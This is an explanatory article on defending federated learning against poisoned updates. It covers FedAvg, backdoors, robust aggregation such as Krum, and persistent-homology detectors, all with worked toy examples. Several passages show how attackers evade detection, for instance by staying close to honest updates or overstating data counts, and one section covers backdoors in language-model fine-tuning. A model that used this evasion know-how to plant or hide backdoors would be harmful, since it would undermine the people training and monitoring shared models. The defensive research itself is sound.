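# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning with topological data analysis

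## Poisoned updates in federated learning and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. For example, the most useful training data for a keyboard app that predicts the next word is what people actually type, but much of that is private. So each phone trains the model on its own text and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines the changes from many phones into one shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit ratings for small firms at WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

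The server receives each participant's changes to the shared model but never the text they were trained on. A participant can therefore send a change that damages the model or plants a backdoor in it, and the server has little except the change itself to examine. A few research groups have tried to detect these poisoned updates with topological data analysis, a set of mathematical tools for describing the shape of a set of points. Whether this helps depends on which poisoned updates simpler measurements miss.

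### One training round

In each round of training, the server sends the current global model to a random subset of the clients, the participants that train on their own data. The model is a list of numbers called weights; one of the small image classifiers in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 of them. Each selected client runs ordinary gradient descent on its data, often for several passes, and ends up with a slightly different local model. The client's update is the local model minus the global one, so it is a list of the same length. Geometrically, it is an arrow from the model the client received to the model it ended with.

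The clients send their updates back and the server averages them. Write uₖ for the update of client k, nₖ for the number of training examples that client holds, n for the total over all clients in the round, and wₜ for the global model in round t. Then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

This weighted average is FedAvg. McMahan and colleagues write it as an average of the local models, which is equivalent because the weights nₖ/n add up to one. This step is generally called aggregation. Most defences either replace the average or remove suspicious updates before computing it.

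### How a client can poison the model

An attacker who controls a client can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training data and lets the training run as usual. The simplest case is label flipping, such as labeling pictures of cats "dog". In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training procedure or edits the update before sending it, for instance by reversing the sign of every number in it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model poisoning and measured how much stronger it is than data poisoning. In a next-word prediction task with 80,000 clients, 8 compromised clients were enough for model poisoning to reach 50% accuracy on a hidden task chosen by the attacker, while data poisoning needed 400.

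Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack makes the global model worse overall, which the operator will notice. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. The trigger can be artificial, such as a white square in the corner of an image, or a naturally occurring feature. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples, a classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so its ordinary test accuracy looks normal. Papers on backdoors therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

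Plain averaging offers almost no protection against either aim. Suppose the model has only two weights and five clients hold equal amounts of data. Four honest clients send the updates (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, 0.0), (1.1, 0.1) and (1.0, −0.1), which average to (1.0, 0.05). The fifth client wants to reverse the model's step to (−1, 0), so it sends (−9.0, −0.2). The five updates then sum to (−5, 0) and average to (−1, 0). *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that, whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses, one client that knows the other updates can make the weighted sum equal any vector. To calculate its update, the client subtracts the others' weighted updates from the vector it wants and divides the result by its own weight.

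An attacker can also get the same result by overstating how much data it has. FedAvg weights each client by its number of training examples, and the server has to trust the number each client reports. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, point out this weakness in a defence that uses the same weights. If the four honest clients above report 100 examples each and the attacker claims 1,600, the attacker holds 80% of the weight. An update of (−1.5, 0) then moves the average to about (−1, 0), and it is less conspicuous than one of −9.

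### What the server sees

In the basic protocol, the server receives each update separately, along with the number of examples the client claims to have used. It usually knows which client sent each update, so it can compare a client with its own past behaviour. However, McMahan and colleagues note that averaging does not require knowing who sent an update, so clients could send theirs anonymously through a network such as Tor.

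The server cannot see the clients' training data, labels or local training runs. It also does not know a backdoor's trigger, so it cannot test for the backdoor by trying the trigger. Some defences assume that the server holds a small clean dataset. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that this is often impractical because the server can hardly know how the clients' data is distributed, and that collecting such data may undermine the privacy that federated learning was designed to protect. The server also does not know how many clients are malicious. Most of the literature assumes that they are a minority, and several defences need an actual number.

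In some deployments, the server sees even less because secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, lets it learn only the sum of the updates. The measurements described next all require the individual updates.

### Length, angle and distance to neighbours

The most obvious thing to measure is an update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the honest updates have lengths between 0.9 and 1.1, and the malicious one has length 9. In norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length and shrinks any longer update to that length, keeping its direction. With a maximum of 1.5, the average in the example is about (0.5, 0.03), so the attacker halves the honest step but no longer reverses it. Clipping does not change a harmful update that is already within the maximum length.

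A second measurement is the angle between updates, usually expressed as its cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Defences differ in which angles they treat as suspicious. FLTrust, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has the server compute its own update from a clean dataset and gives zero weight to any client update more than 90 degrees from it. FoolsGold penalises updates that are too closely aligned with one another, on the reasoning that clients controlled by one attacker pursue the same goal while honest clients with varied data do not. FLAME groups updates by angle, keeps the main cluster, clips those updates to the median length and adds random noise.

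The best-known rule based on distance is Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues. An earlier idea was to pick the update with the smallest total distance to all the others, but two cooperating attackers can defeat that. One sends a vector so remote that it shifts the centre of the whole set, and the other places its update at the shifted centre. Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. If there are n updates and at most f are malicious, the score of update i is

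s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ closest to uᵢ

and the server adopts the single update with the lowest score. In the example n is 5 and f is 1, so each score adds up two squared distances. All four honest updates score 0.07; the malicious one scores about 198. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages the several lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners clearly prefer it.

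Krum's proof of robustness requires more than 2f + 2 clients. It also requires that the honest updates be independent draws from the same distribution, and that their spread be small compared with the length of the true gradient.

### Why non-IID data blurs all of this

Federated data rarely meets those conditions. Clients' datasets are non-IID, meaning they follow different distributions. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, list the usual forms: clients hold different mixes of labels, different kinds of input, different relations between input and label, or very different amounts of data. Honest clients then pull the model in different directions, and some of their updates look like outliers even without an attacker.

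In a second invented round, the four honest clients have data that differ from client to client, and their updates average (1, 0.25).

| Client | Update | Length | Angle to the honest average | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 4° | 23.0 |
| Honest B | (0, 3) | 3.0 | 76° | 29.3 |
| Honest C | (−1, −1) | 1.4 | 149° | 10.3 |
| Honest D | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 59° | 17.3 |
| Malicious | (−0.5, −1) | 1.1 | 131° | 7.5 |

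The malicious update is the shortest of the five, so clipping doesn't change it. Its direction differs from the honest average, but the update from honest client C differs even more, so an angle test strict enough to exclude the malicious update also excludes C's. Krum selects the malicious update as the most trustworthy of the five.

Experiments show the same problem at realistic scale. Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by splitting the classes unevenly among clients, with a smaller value of the parameter α making the split more uneven. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on evenly split data and on data split with α = 0.5. One of the attacks, MinMax, keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, so it can stray farther when the honest updates are more spread out. On the handwritten digits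 of the MNIST dataset, with one local step per round, accuracy under MinMax averaged 87.2% across the defences with the even split and 27.6% with the uneven one. Without an attack, the uneven split lowered accuracy by only about three points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the drop under attack was smaller, from 67.1% to 49.9%. Backdoors also succeeded more often with the uneven split. In the same MNIST setting, their average success rate against Krum rose from 11.7% to 39.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data. FLTrust, the defence that needs clean data on the server, held up best against model poisoning.

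A defence can even do worse than no defence. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and a data split of α = 0.3. When the attackers sent large random noise, plain averaging fell to 9.4% accuracy, about the level of guessing, while Multi-Krum reached 72.6%. When they sent small perturbations within the spread of honest updates, plain averaging reached 68.1% and Multi-Krum only 38.7%, even though Multi-Krum was given the true number of attackers. Al-Masri attributes this to the distance filter discarding useful updates from honest clients whose unusual data places them far from the others. *ProDiGy* (2025) also reports that competing robust rules often did no better than guessing on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious.

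Simple measurements may still be useful. Al-Masri's own method uses only each update's distance from the coordinate-by-coordinate median, and changes no weights unless some update is clearly extreme. It scored 72.4% under the noise and 68.5% under the small perturbations. Al-Masri did not test it against attackers who know the rule, but a more elaborate defence should beat this simple baseline.

Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule for combining updates by its worst-case error, which is the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the spread of the honest updates. For every rule that combines n updates, f of them malicious, this ratio is at least f/(n − 2f). With ten clients and three attackers, the worst-case squared distance is therefore at least 0.75 times the honest spread. The same bound applies to a topological filter that uses only the current round's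 updates, though the filter might still do better in the cases that occur in practice.

### The topological proposal

Length, angle and Krum's score each reduce an update to a single number, while topological methods describe how a whole set of points is arranged. For example, eight points evenly spaced around a circle form one ring, while eight points at the corners of two well-separated squares form two separate pieces. If adjacent points are the same distance apart in both sets, every point has two nearest neighbours at that distance, so a score that adds up those two distances is the same for every point in both sets. Persistent homology, the main tool in this literature, records such pieces and rings in a persistence diagram. This could reveal poisoning that changes the arrangement even where no single number looks odd, but an attack could also leave the arrangement unchanged.

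The methods differ mostly in what they treat as a point. If each point is a client's whole update, the shape of the point cloud describes one round's submissions. A point can also be a neuron inside one submitted model, or a weight of the global model, which the server follows from round to round. If the points are records in a client's own dataset, as in *pTopoFL* (Vomo-Donfack, Hoszu and Ginot, 2026), the client has to compute the summary and send it to the server.

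Only a handful of papers are directly relevant. Ma and Gao (2023), in *Federated learning backdoor attack detection with persistence diagram*, applied topological data analysis to backdoors. Alipourjeddi and Miri (2025), in *Topology-Driven Defense*, applied it to model poisoning and claim high detection accuracy even on non-IID and highly unbalanced data, where the older measurements struggle. Other work combines topology with federated learning for a different purpose. *FedTopo* (2025) uses topological summaries to align honest clients' models, not to detect attackers. Zhang and colleagues' 17 defences include no topological method, and neither do the defences for which Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks, so neither comparison independently tests the topological claims.

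## How persistent homology turns points into a diagram

Most of these methods begin with the same computation, which takes a point cloud (a finite set of points with a distance between each pair) and returns the distances at which the points link up into pieces and loops. An invented round with six clients and a two-weight model illustrates every step. Four honest clients send the updates P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and S = (1, 1), the corners of a square. Two malicious clients send X = (4, 0) and Y = (4.2, 0).

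### Joining points as a threshold rises

Pick a threshold t and draw an edge between any two points no more than t apart. Where three points are all joined to one another, fill in the triangle between them. Where four are all joined, fill in the solid tetrahedron, and so on for larger groups. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at threshold t. Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, defines it as the collection of all non-empty sets of points whose diameter, the largest distance between any two members, is at most t:

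Rips(t) = {σ : d(x, y) ≤ t for all x and y in σ}

Each such set is called a simplex, and it can be a point, an edge, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Raising t can only add simplices, so the complexes form a growing family called the Vietoris–Rips filtration. The filtration changes only when t reaches the distance between two of the points. The six updates have 15 pairwise distances, but the number of pieces or loops changes at only four values of t.

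| Threshold | New edges | Connected pieces | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | X to Y | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | the four sides of the honest square | 2 | 1 |
| √2 ≈ 1.414 | the two diagonals of the square | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Q to X | 1 | 0 |

At threshold 1, the sides of the square enclose an empty region. At √2, the diagonals appear and the triangles beside them fill that region. More edges appear between 3.16 and 4.32, but each one immediately completes a filled triangle, so no further loop opens.

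Some papers use a different scale. For example, *Delaunay-Rips filtration* (2025) joins two points when they are at most 2t apart, which would halve every threshold in the table. All thresholds below are full distances.

### Births, deaths and the diagram

Homology uses algebra to count pieces and holes. H0 counts connected pieces, and H1 counts loops around a region that no filled triangles cover. Persistent homology follows each feature as the threshold rises. A feature's birth is the threshold at which it appears, its death is the threshold at which it merges into another feature or fills in, and its persistence is death minus birth. People often draw each feature as a bar from birth to death.

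At threshold 0 every point is a separate piece, so all six H0 bars start there. Each time an edge joins two pieces, one bar ends. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual rule that a piece dies when it merges with an older one. Here all the pieces are equally old, so the choice of which one dies is arbitrary, and only the thresholds where bars end carry information. Five bars end, at 0.2, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the sixth never ends because one piece always remains. H1 has a single bar, for the loop around the square, which is born at 1 and dies at √2, giving it a persistence of about 0.41.

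The persistence diagram plots each bar as a point in the plane, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis. All points lie above the diagonal where birth equals death. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, measure a feature's importance by the difference between its point's two coordinates, so points close to the diagonal count as minor.

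Removing X and Y shows which bars the attackers create. The honest square alone has three H0 deaths at 1, one endless bar and the same loop, so the loop does not come from the attack. The malicious pair adds exactly two bars, which end at 0.2 and 3. The short bar's length is the distance between the two malicious updates, and the long bar's length is the distance from them to the nearest honest update. If X had attacked alone, only the long bar would be new.

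Krum, the distance-based rule described earlier, would also have caught this attack. If the server assumes two attackers, the Krum score is 2 for every honest update, 9.04 for X and 10.28 for Y. Six clients are one too few for Krum's proof to apply, but the scores still clearly separate X and Y from the honest updates. The H0 deaths always equal the merging distances in single-linkage clustering, a much older method that repeatedly joins the two closest groups, so a detector that uses only H0 has no more information than that clustering provides. If topology adds something new, it has to come from loops and higher-dimensional holes, or from a better way of summarising the same merging distances.

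### How a program finds the bars

With six points, one can read the bars off a drawing, but a program needs a procedure that works in any dimension. The program adds the simplices one at a time, in order of diameter. Each new simplex either creates a feature or ends one (Skraba and Turner, 2020, *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*). An edge that joins two separate pieces ends one of them, while an edge within one piece creates a loop. A triangle either ends a loop or encloses a void.

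Of the 15 edges in the example, five each join two pieces into one, and the other ten each create a loop. Nine of the loops fill in at the same threshold where they appear, so they have zero persistence and do not enter the diagram. Bauer observes that most features that arise during the computation have zero persistence.

The program uses a form of Gaussian elimination to match each creation with the right ending. Each edge has a column listing its two endpoints, and each triangle has a column listing its three edges. When the program adds two columns, entries that occur in both cancel. It processes the columns in order of arrival, adding earlier columns to each new one until the new column is empty or its last entry differs from that of every earlier column.

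Take the side RS, the last of the square's four sides to arrive:

- Its column starts as R + S.
- Adding the column of QS, which is Q + S, leaves Q + R.
- Adding PR leaves P + Q.
- Adding PQ leaves nothing.

The empty column shows that RS has closed a loop. When the triangle PRS arrives at √2, its column is PR + RS + PS. The triangle PQS arrived just before it, and adding the PQS column to the PRS column cancels PS and leaves PQ + PR + QS + RS, the outline of the square. The last entry is RS, so the program pairs RS with PRS and records a loop born at 1 that dies at √2.

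### Measuring the difference between two diagrams

A server may compare this round's diagram with last round's, or one client's diagram with another's. The two diagrams can have different numbers of points, so the standard distances use a matching, which pairs every point of each diagram either with a point of the other or with the diagonal, as if the feature had shrunk to nothing. The shift of a pair is the larger of the change in birth and the change in death. Moving a point to the diagonal takes a shift of half its persistence.

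The bottleneck distance is the largest shift in the best matching. The p-Wasserstein distance combines all the shifts:

d_B = min over matchings of (largest shift)

W_p = min over matchings of (Σ shiftᵖ)^(1/p)

*On the Spectral Synthesis of Lipschitz Vectorizations of Persistence Diagrams* (2026) defines both distances this way. As p grows, the largest shift dominates the sum and W_p approaches the bottleneck distance.

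The H0 diagrams of the honest square and of all six updates both have three deaths at 1 and one endless bar, and these match exactly. The diagram of all six updates also has bars that end at 0.2 and 3. These have no partners, so they are matched to the diagonal, with shifts of 0.1 and 1.5. The bottleneck distance is therefore 1.5, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is 1.6. The bottleneck distance would be the same without the short bar, so it doesn't reflect that the attackers sent nearly identical updates.

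Skraba and Turner report that the 2-Wasserstein distance has worked much better than the bottleneck distance in applications. For p = 1, they measure how far a point moves by adding the changes in its birth and death instead of taking the larger change. Moving a point to the diagonal therefore adds its whole persistence to the distance, and the distance in the example is 3.2. A threshold that one paper sets for a Wasserstein distance may therefore be wrong for another paper's software.

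### Turning a diagram into a few numbers

Most classifiers and outlier tests need a list of fixed length, but the number of points varies from diagram to diagram. Topological descriptors therefore summarise each diagram in a fixed number of values. The endless H0 bar would make several of these values infinite, so researchers usually leave it out, as Vomo-Donfack and colleagues do in their published code.

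The simplest descriptor is the Betti number, the number of features present at a given threshold. At threshold 2, the six updates have an H0 Betti number of 2 and an H1 Betti number of 0. Plotting the Betti number against the threshold gives the Betti curve. The H0 curve starts at 6, falls to 5 at threshold 0.2 and to 2 at threshold 1, and reaches 1 at threshold 3. The honest square's H0 curve drops from 4 to 1 at threshold 1 and stays there. The clearest sign of the attack is that there are two pieces instead of one between thresholds 1 and 3.

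A program has to sample this curve at chosen thresholds, and the choice affects what it can detect. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues use 20 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to the 95th percentile of the H0 deaths. For the six updates, that percentile is 2.6 with the usual interpolation. The samples would show two pieces from 1 onwards but stop before the pair joins the rest. They would therefore be the same if the attackers were a little closer or, apart from a rescaling, much farther away. *Hierarchical Persistence Velocity for Network Anomaly Detection* (Khormali, 2025) describes another option, the Vector of Averaged Bettis, which averages the curve over each interval and so also picks up features that appear and disappear between two sampling points.

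Other descriptors use the lengths of the bars. Maximum persistence is the length of the longest finite bar, and total persistence is the sum of all the lengths. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues use the square root of the sum of squared lengths, which they call the amplitude. Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the bars. If bar i has length ℓᵢ and L is the total persistence, then

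E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = ℓᵢ / L

The entropy is zero when there is only one bar and highest when all bars are equally long. For the six updates, the H0 bars have lengths 0.2, 1, 1, 1 and 3, so L is 6.2. The shares pᵢ are about 0.03, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.48, and the entropy is 1.34.

| H0 descriptor | Honest square | All six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Finite bars | 3 | 5 |
| Maximum persistence | 1 | 3 |
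| Total persistence | 3 | 6.2 |
| Amplitude | 1.73 | 3.47 |
| Persistence entropy | 1.10 | 1.34 |

The number of finite H0 bars is always one less than the number of distinct points, however the points are arranged, so that row shows only that two more clients took part. The next three rows grow as the malicious pair moves away from the square. Entropy rises at first, because the attack adds bars, but then falls as the long bar takes up more of the total length. When the gap between the pair and the square is about 5.8, entropy is back to 1.10, the same as with no attack, and at a gap of 30 it is 0.44. A detector that flags only high entropy would therefore miss the more distant attackers, and one that flags only low entropy would miss the nearer ones.

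Khormali discusses two other descriptors that keep more of the diagram than a single number does but have more settings to choose. A persistence landscape turns every point of the diagram into a triangular bump and records the highest bump at each threshold, then the second highest, and so on. A persistence image blurs the points onto a grid of pixels.

### Small movements of the points cause small changes

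Honest updates vary from round to round because clients train on random batches of data. A diagram is useful for detection only if such small variations can't change it completely. The stability theorem, which Cohen-Steiner and colleagues proved for functions, guarantees this when diagrams are compared by bottleneck distance. If two reasonably well-behaved functions on the same space differ by at most δ everywhere, the bottleneck distance between their persistence diagrams is at most δ.

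The Vietoris–Rips filtration fits this setting because it comes from a function that assigns each simplex its diameter. If every point moves by at most ε, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2ε, since both may move. The diameter of every simplex therefore changes by at most 2ε, and so the diagram shifts by at most 2ε.

The general version also covers sets with different numbers of points. It uses the Hausdorff distance d_H, which is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the nearest point of the other set. For point clouds A and B,

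d_B(diagram of A, diagram of B) ≤ 2 · d_H(A, B)

Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) give a slightly stronger result in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*. They replace the Hausdorff distance with the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which depends only on the distances between points within each set. For two sets in the same space, it is never larger than the Hausdorff distance.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If two points at 0 and 1 on a line move to −0.1 and 1.1, the Hausdorff distance between the old and new sets is 0.1, but the H0 death moves from 1 to 1.2, a shift of 0.2. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues also join points by their full distance but state the bound without the 2, which this example contradicts. The bound does hold without the 2 for the related Čech filtration, which fills in a set of points when balls of radius t around them have a point in common (*Curse of Dimensionality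 on Persistence Diagrams*, 2024).

In the six-point example, the theorem gives only a loose bound. Y is 3.2 away from its nearest honest update, so the Hausdorff distance between the honest square and the full set is 3.2 and the bound is 6.4, while the actual bottleneck distance is 1.5. A single remote point is enough to make the bound this large, so the theorem does not rule out one client greatly changing the diagram. It does guarantee that a malicious update within ε of some honest update changes the diagram by at most 2ε, which matters for attackers who know the test.

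Chazal and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for dissimilarities that violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This is useful because some detectors compare points by correlation or angle. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, use one minus the correlation between two neurons' activity. If none of these dissimilarities changes by more than δ, the diagram shifts by at most δ.

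### Why Wasserstein distances need further conditions

The bottleneck distance depends only on the largest shift, whereas a Wasserstein distance adds up many small ones. For example, a ladder has 100 rungs, each 1 long and 10 apart, with a point at each end of every rung. If every point moves outwards by 0.1, each rung becomes 1.2 long, and 100 H0 deaths move from 1 to 1.2. The bottleneck distance between the H0 diagrams is 0.2, but the 1-Wasserstein distance is 100 × 0.2 = 20. A longer ladder would make the 1-Wasserstein distance larger still, although no point moves farther, so no fixed multiple of the Hausdorff distance can bound it for point clouds of every size.

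An older stability theorem for Wasserstein distances covers functions of limited steepness on a suitable space, and it requires p to be at least as large as the space's dimension. Skraba and Turner call it "one of the most misunderstood and miscited results" in topological data analysis. The mistakes they list include applying it to Vietoris–Rips filtrations and using p = 1 or p = 2 with high-dimensional data. Model updates have one dimension per weight, so they are very high-dimensional.

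Skraba and Turner prove a replacement for point clouds, which bounds the Wasserstein distance by a constant times a combined measure of how far all the points move, not just the farthest. The simplest version of the constant grows quickly with the number of points. For loops among six points and p = 1, it is 1,176. This is a worst-case figure, and real changes are usually much smaller. However, they also show with counterexamples that in three or more dimensions there is no limit on how many loops a single moving point can affect, unless the number of points is limited too.

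Vomo-Donfack and colleagues base part of their theory on Wasserstein stability with respect to the Hausdorff distance. They list it as an assumption with an unspecified constant c, and at one point cite the bottleneck theorem for it. Some constant exists because they compute each diagram from at most 200 points, but the resulting guarantee could be very weak.

### What a diagram cannot register

The filtration uses nothing but the distances between points. Any change that preserves all of these distances leaves the diagram exactly as it was:

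- Translation: adding the same vector to every update has no effect. The server can therefore use the clients' full local models instead of their updates and get the same diagram, because within a round the two differ only by the global model. It also means that the diagram holds no information about where the updates as a group would take the model.
- Rotation: turning all the updates together around any point has no effect, so the diagram is independent of which weights the clients changed, as long as the distances stay the same.
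- Reflection: reversing the sign of every number in every update has no effect. If only the attackers reverse their signs, the distances between them and the honest clients generally change, and the diagram can change too.
- Labels: swapping the clients' names has no effect. If X and Y were honest and the four corners of the square malicious, the diagram would be identical.

A detector needs an extra step to name a suspect from the diagram. This is easy for H0 because the program records which edge ended the long bar. Removing that edge, which runs from Q to X, splits the clients into a group of four and a group of two. Deciding which group is malicious requires a further assumption, such as an honest majority. Loops are harder to trace. Zheng and colleagues extract a closed path of edges for each long-lived loop, but acknowledge that several paths can represent the same loop.

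Uniform scaling only stretches the diagram. If every client doubles its update, every distance doubles, and so do all births and deaths. The H0 deaths become 0.4, 2, 2, 2 and 6, and the loop lasts from 2 to about 2.83. Maximum and total persistence also double. Entropy stays at 1.34 because it depends only on each bar's share of the total. The sampled Betti curves of Vomo-Donfack and colleagues also stay the same, since their sampling thresholds scale with the data. If updates shrink as training converges, an alarm level set for total persistence in an early round will be too high in later rounds, while one set for entropy does not have this problem.

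Two point clouds can even have the same diagram when no translation, rotation or reflection turns one into the other. If Y moves from (4.2, 0) to (−0.2, 0), next to the honest update P, and the other points stay in place, the short bar comes from Y and P and the long bar from X alone. The H0 deaths are still 0.2, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the loop still lasts from 1 to √2. Every distance and descriptor computed from the diagram is therefore the same as in the original round, even though that round had two attackers close together and far from everyone else, while the new one has a single remote update and another that nearly copies an honest client.

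## Treating each client's update as one point

In the most direct application of persistent homology to federated learning, the server treats each update in a round as a single point and measures the distance between every pair of points, as in the six-client example. Ten clients give ten points and 45 distances, regardless of how many weights the model has.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to run persistent homology on such a cloud of client updates to find poisoned ones. Alipourjeddi and Miri build their diagrams from the weights of the global model. The title and keywords of Ma and Gao's paper mention persistent homology and a classifier but do not make clear what counts as a point. However, several defences group the same points using older methods whose computation is almost the same as H0's, so their results give some idea of how a topological detector would perform.

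### Distance or angle

The server can compare two updates by ordinary Euclidean distance or by the angle θ between them. The cosine dissimilarity is 1 − cos θ, which is 0 for updates that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. The two measures are closely related. If the server first rescales every update to length 1, then for any two of them

‖u − v‖² = 2 · (1 − cos θ)

so pieces merge in the same order under both. Switching to cosine dissimilarity amounts to discarding the lengths. An attacker then can't change its position in the cloud by scaling its update, but the server also can't see that an update is too long. In the example, the honest update Q = (1, 0) and the malicious updates X = (4, 0) and Y = (4.2, 0) all point the same way, so they merge at threshold 0 and the gap of 3 disappears. The honest update P = (0, 0) has no direction at all, and the server has to leave it out.

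With cosine dissimilarity, the server must compare the clients' updates, not their full models. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the global model is (100, 100), the local models are (101, 100) and (100, 101), and their cosine is 0.99995. Euclidean distances are the same for updates and full models.

### H0 repeats single-linkage clustering

A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the points without forming a loop, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the edges from shortest to longest and keeping each one that joins two separate pieces. Those are exactly the edges that end an H0 bar, so the finite H0 deaths are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. In the example, the tree consists of the edge from X to Y (length 0.2), three sides of the honest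 square (length 1 each) and the edge from Q to X (length 3).

At each step, single-linkage clustering joins the two groups connected by the shortest edge between separate groups, which is also the next edge that Kruskal's algorithm keeps. The two therefore make the same joins at the same distances, although they may order ties differently.

Unlike the diagram, clustering also keeps track of which client is which. A merge tree, which clustering software usually draws as a dendrogram, records which groups join at each distance. In the original round, X and Y join at 0.2, the four honest clients join at 1, and the two groups join at 3. In the altered round with the same diagram, where Y lies next to P, Y and P join first, and X joins the others only at 3. The server has to keep this tree to name suspects, which adds almost no work because the program finds every join anyway.

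Loops could add information that single linkage lacks, but there is little reason to expect this with so few points in so many dimensions. No loop can appear before the smallest distance between two clients or survive past the largest. If all the distances lie between 9.5 and 10.5, for instance, no loop can last longer than 1. Independent random vectors with many entries tend to be almost equally far apart, so honest updates that behaved like them would produce only short-lived loops. There is also no reason to expect the usual attacks to arrange the updates in a ring.

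### Attackers who stay close to honest clients

Suppose the malicious clients in the example send (2, 0) and (2.1, 0) instead. X is now as far from Q as Q's honest neighbours are. The pair still moves the average from the honest (0.5, 0.5) to about (1.02, 0.33), but the H0 deaths become 0.1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, without the long bar that revealed the attack. Krum also fails. Its score is 2 for each honest client, 1.22 for Y and 1.01 for X, so the server would adopt X's update.

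The only remaining sign of the attack is the short bar, which ends at 0.1 because the two attackers' updates are much closer to each other than any two honest clients' updates are. Six honest clients whose nearest gaps were all 1 would produce five bars ending at 1, so only that one bar differs. Analysts usually treat a bar this short as noise, and a descriptor such as maximum persistence is unaffected by it. A detector would have to flag unusually close updates as suspicious, but two honest clients with nearly identical data could produce the same bar.

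### What HDBSCAN changes

Several defences group clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that extends single linkage. FLAME uses it to find the main cluster of updates by the angles between them. FreqFed first converts each update into frequencies, as JPEG compression does with images, then clusters the updates by their low-frequency components. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters automatically (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking the Illusion*).

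HDBSCAN first measures how crowded each point's surroundings are. The core distance of a point is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a setting called min_samples. The algorithm then replaces the distance between two points a and b with

d_k(a, b) = max{core_k(a), core_k(b), d(a, b)}

and builds the single-linkage tree of the new distances. It ignores groups smaller than a second setting, min_cluster_size, keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of thresholds, and labels the remaining points as outliers.

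With k = 1 the adjustment does nothing, because the distance between two points is never less than the distance from either one to its nearest neighbour. The tree is then the same one that underlies H0. With k = 2 the adjustment can remove the evidence of collusion. For the attackers at (2, 0) and (2.1, 0), the second-nearest neighbour is the honest client Q, at distances of 1 and 1.1. The adjusted distance between the attackers is therefore 1.1, and the bar that ended at 0.1 now ends at 1.1. More generally, if everyone else is far away, a group of m colluding clients stops looking unusually tight once k reaches m. This helps in finding a dense majority, but is harmful if the purpose is to catch a small group whose updates agree too closely.

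### FedGraph

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, start from the premise that malicious updates agree too closely because they share a backdoor goal, while honest updates are dispersed. Their setting is the fine-tuning of large language models with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Each update still has 16,777,216 entries. In every round, the server does the following:

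1. It computes the cosine between every two updates and draws an edge between two clients if the cosine is above 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers from the resulting graph. Degree centrality is the number of neighbours. Betweenness centrality counts how often the client lies on a shortest path between two others. Closeness centrality is higher when the client's paths to the others are short.
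3. It runs HDBSCAN on these three-number "fingerprints" and gives outliers zero weight in the average. With ten clients a cluster needs at least six members, and min_samples is 1.

So the final step does build the tree behind H0, but from the fingerprints rather than the updates. An appendix gives the fingerprints from two example rounds, each with four malicious and six honest clients.

| Example round | Each malicious client | Each honest client |
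|---|---|---|
| Honest clients dispersed | 3 neighbours, closeness about 0.34 | no neighbours, closeness 0 |
| Honest clients densely linked | 3 neighbours, closeness 0.33 to 0.36 | 5 neighbours, closeness 0.64 to 0.67 |

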